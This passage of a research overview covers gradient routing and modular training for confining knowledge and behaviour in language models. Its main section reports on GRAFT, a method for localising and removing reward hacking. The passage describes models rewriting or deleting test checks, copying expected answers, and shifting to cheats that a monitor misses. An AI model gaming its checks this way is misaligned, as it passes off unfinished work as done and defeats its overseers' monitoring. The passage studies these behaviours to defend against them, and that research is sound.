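In a separate test with Spanish and English stories, the researchers measured how much unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the remaining weights of a 64-million-parameter model learned as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Leakage fell as models grew, but the researchers tested no model larger than this one.

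Masking doesn't always work so well. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried to confine memorised text to chosen feed-forward neurons, but this made the model worse even before those neurons were removed. Removing them did further damage, which increased as training went on. Part of the reason may be that the experiment also kept ordinary text from updating the memorisation neurons, a stricter separation than Shilov and colleagues imposed on their unlabelled data.

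*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends routing to larger models. It routes different capabilities to separate modules, so a single training run replaces many runs on differently filtered data. As the models grew, the modules' results stayed close to those of filtering. Like masking, this method controls what a model knows or can do rather than what it tends to do.

### Confining a tendency to cheat

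Cloud and colleagues had tried routing on the behaviour of an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost in a small simulated world. They trained separate parts of its network for the two goals and kept only the diamond part. With labels for 5% of outcomes, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models that learn to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different answers and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. If the reward has a loophole, such as a test that the model can rewrite, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

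Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of neurons to every feed-forward block, one to keep (R) and one to discard (F). With L_ok for the loss on attempts the monitor doesn't flag, L_flag for the loss on flagged attempts and L_anchor for the loss on separate practice tasks, the gradients for the two sets are

g_R ∝ ∇_R (L_ok + L_anchor)

g_F ∝ ∇_F (L_ok + 2 L_flag)

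Flagged attempts therefore update only F, but they still earn full reward. The factor of 2 makes up for the missing update to R. Without this factor, training would favour undetected cheating, and the monitor would in effect become part of the reward. The practice tasks run with F switched off so that R learns to work alone.

#### Results

The main test used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns its solution and the code that checks it. The monitor could detect only one form of cheating, in which the model replaces the check with one that always passes. With a reward penalty, the model stopped doing this but learned to delete part of the check instead, which it did on about 26% of attempts.

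With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while F was active. After the researchers removed F, it cheated on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers trained the same added neurons without routing and then removed one set, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so routing accounted for most of the reduction in cheating.

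The discarded neurons had learned to cheat in more than one way. On programming problems with a similar format, the model with F cheated on 39.6% of attempts, often by copying the expected answers into its code, which it couldn't do in the training puzzle. Without F, the rate was 9.9%, close to the original model's 11.5%. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, F added almost no cheating, and removing it lowered performance by 3–7 points.

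Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of them. The researchers point out that ignoring such an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the instruction, cheating stayed below about 5% for most methods, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

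#### What remains uncertain

It isn't clear why R doesn't learn undetected cheating. The model may rarely explore other tricks once F has learned one that works. This could explain the result in the arithmetic puzzle, but not in the imitation experiment, where the training sessions were fixed in advance. Absorption is another possibility, but Shilov and colleagues had reported a clear difference in gradient size between the two sets of neurons for knowledge, and Ward and colleagues didn't see one in exploratory tests.

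The method can also fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because R then has no honest solutions to learn from. Unflagged attempts update both sets, so useful skills can end up in F, and removing F removes them too. GRAFT also depends on a monitor that recognises at least some of the unwanted behaviour. A rewritten test is easier to recognise than a breach of a broad value such as fairness, where people may disagree about which answers to flag.
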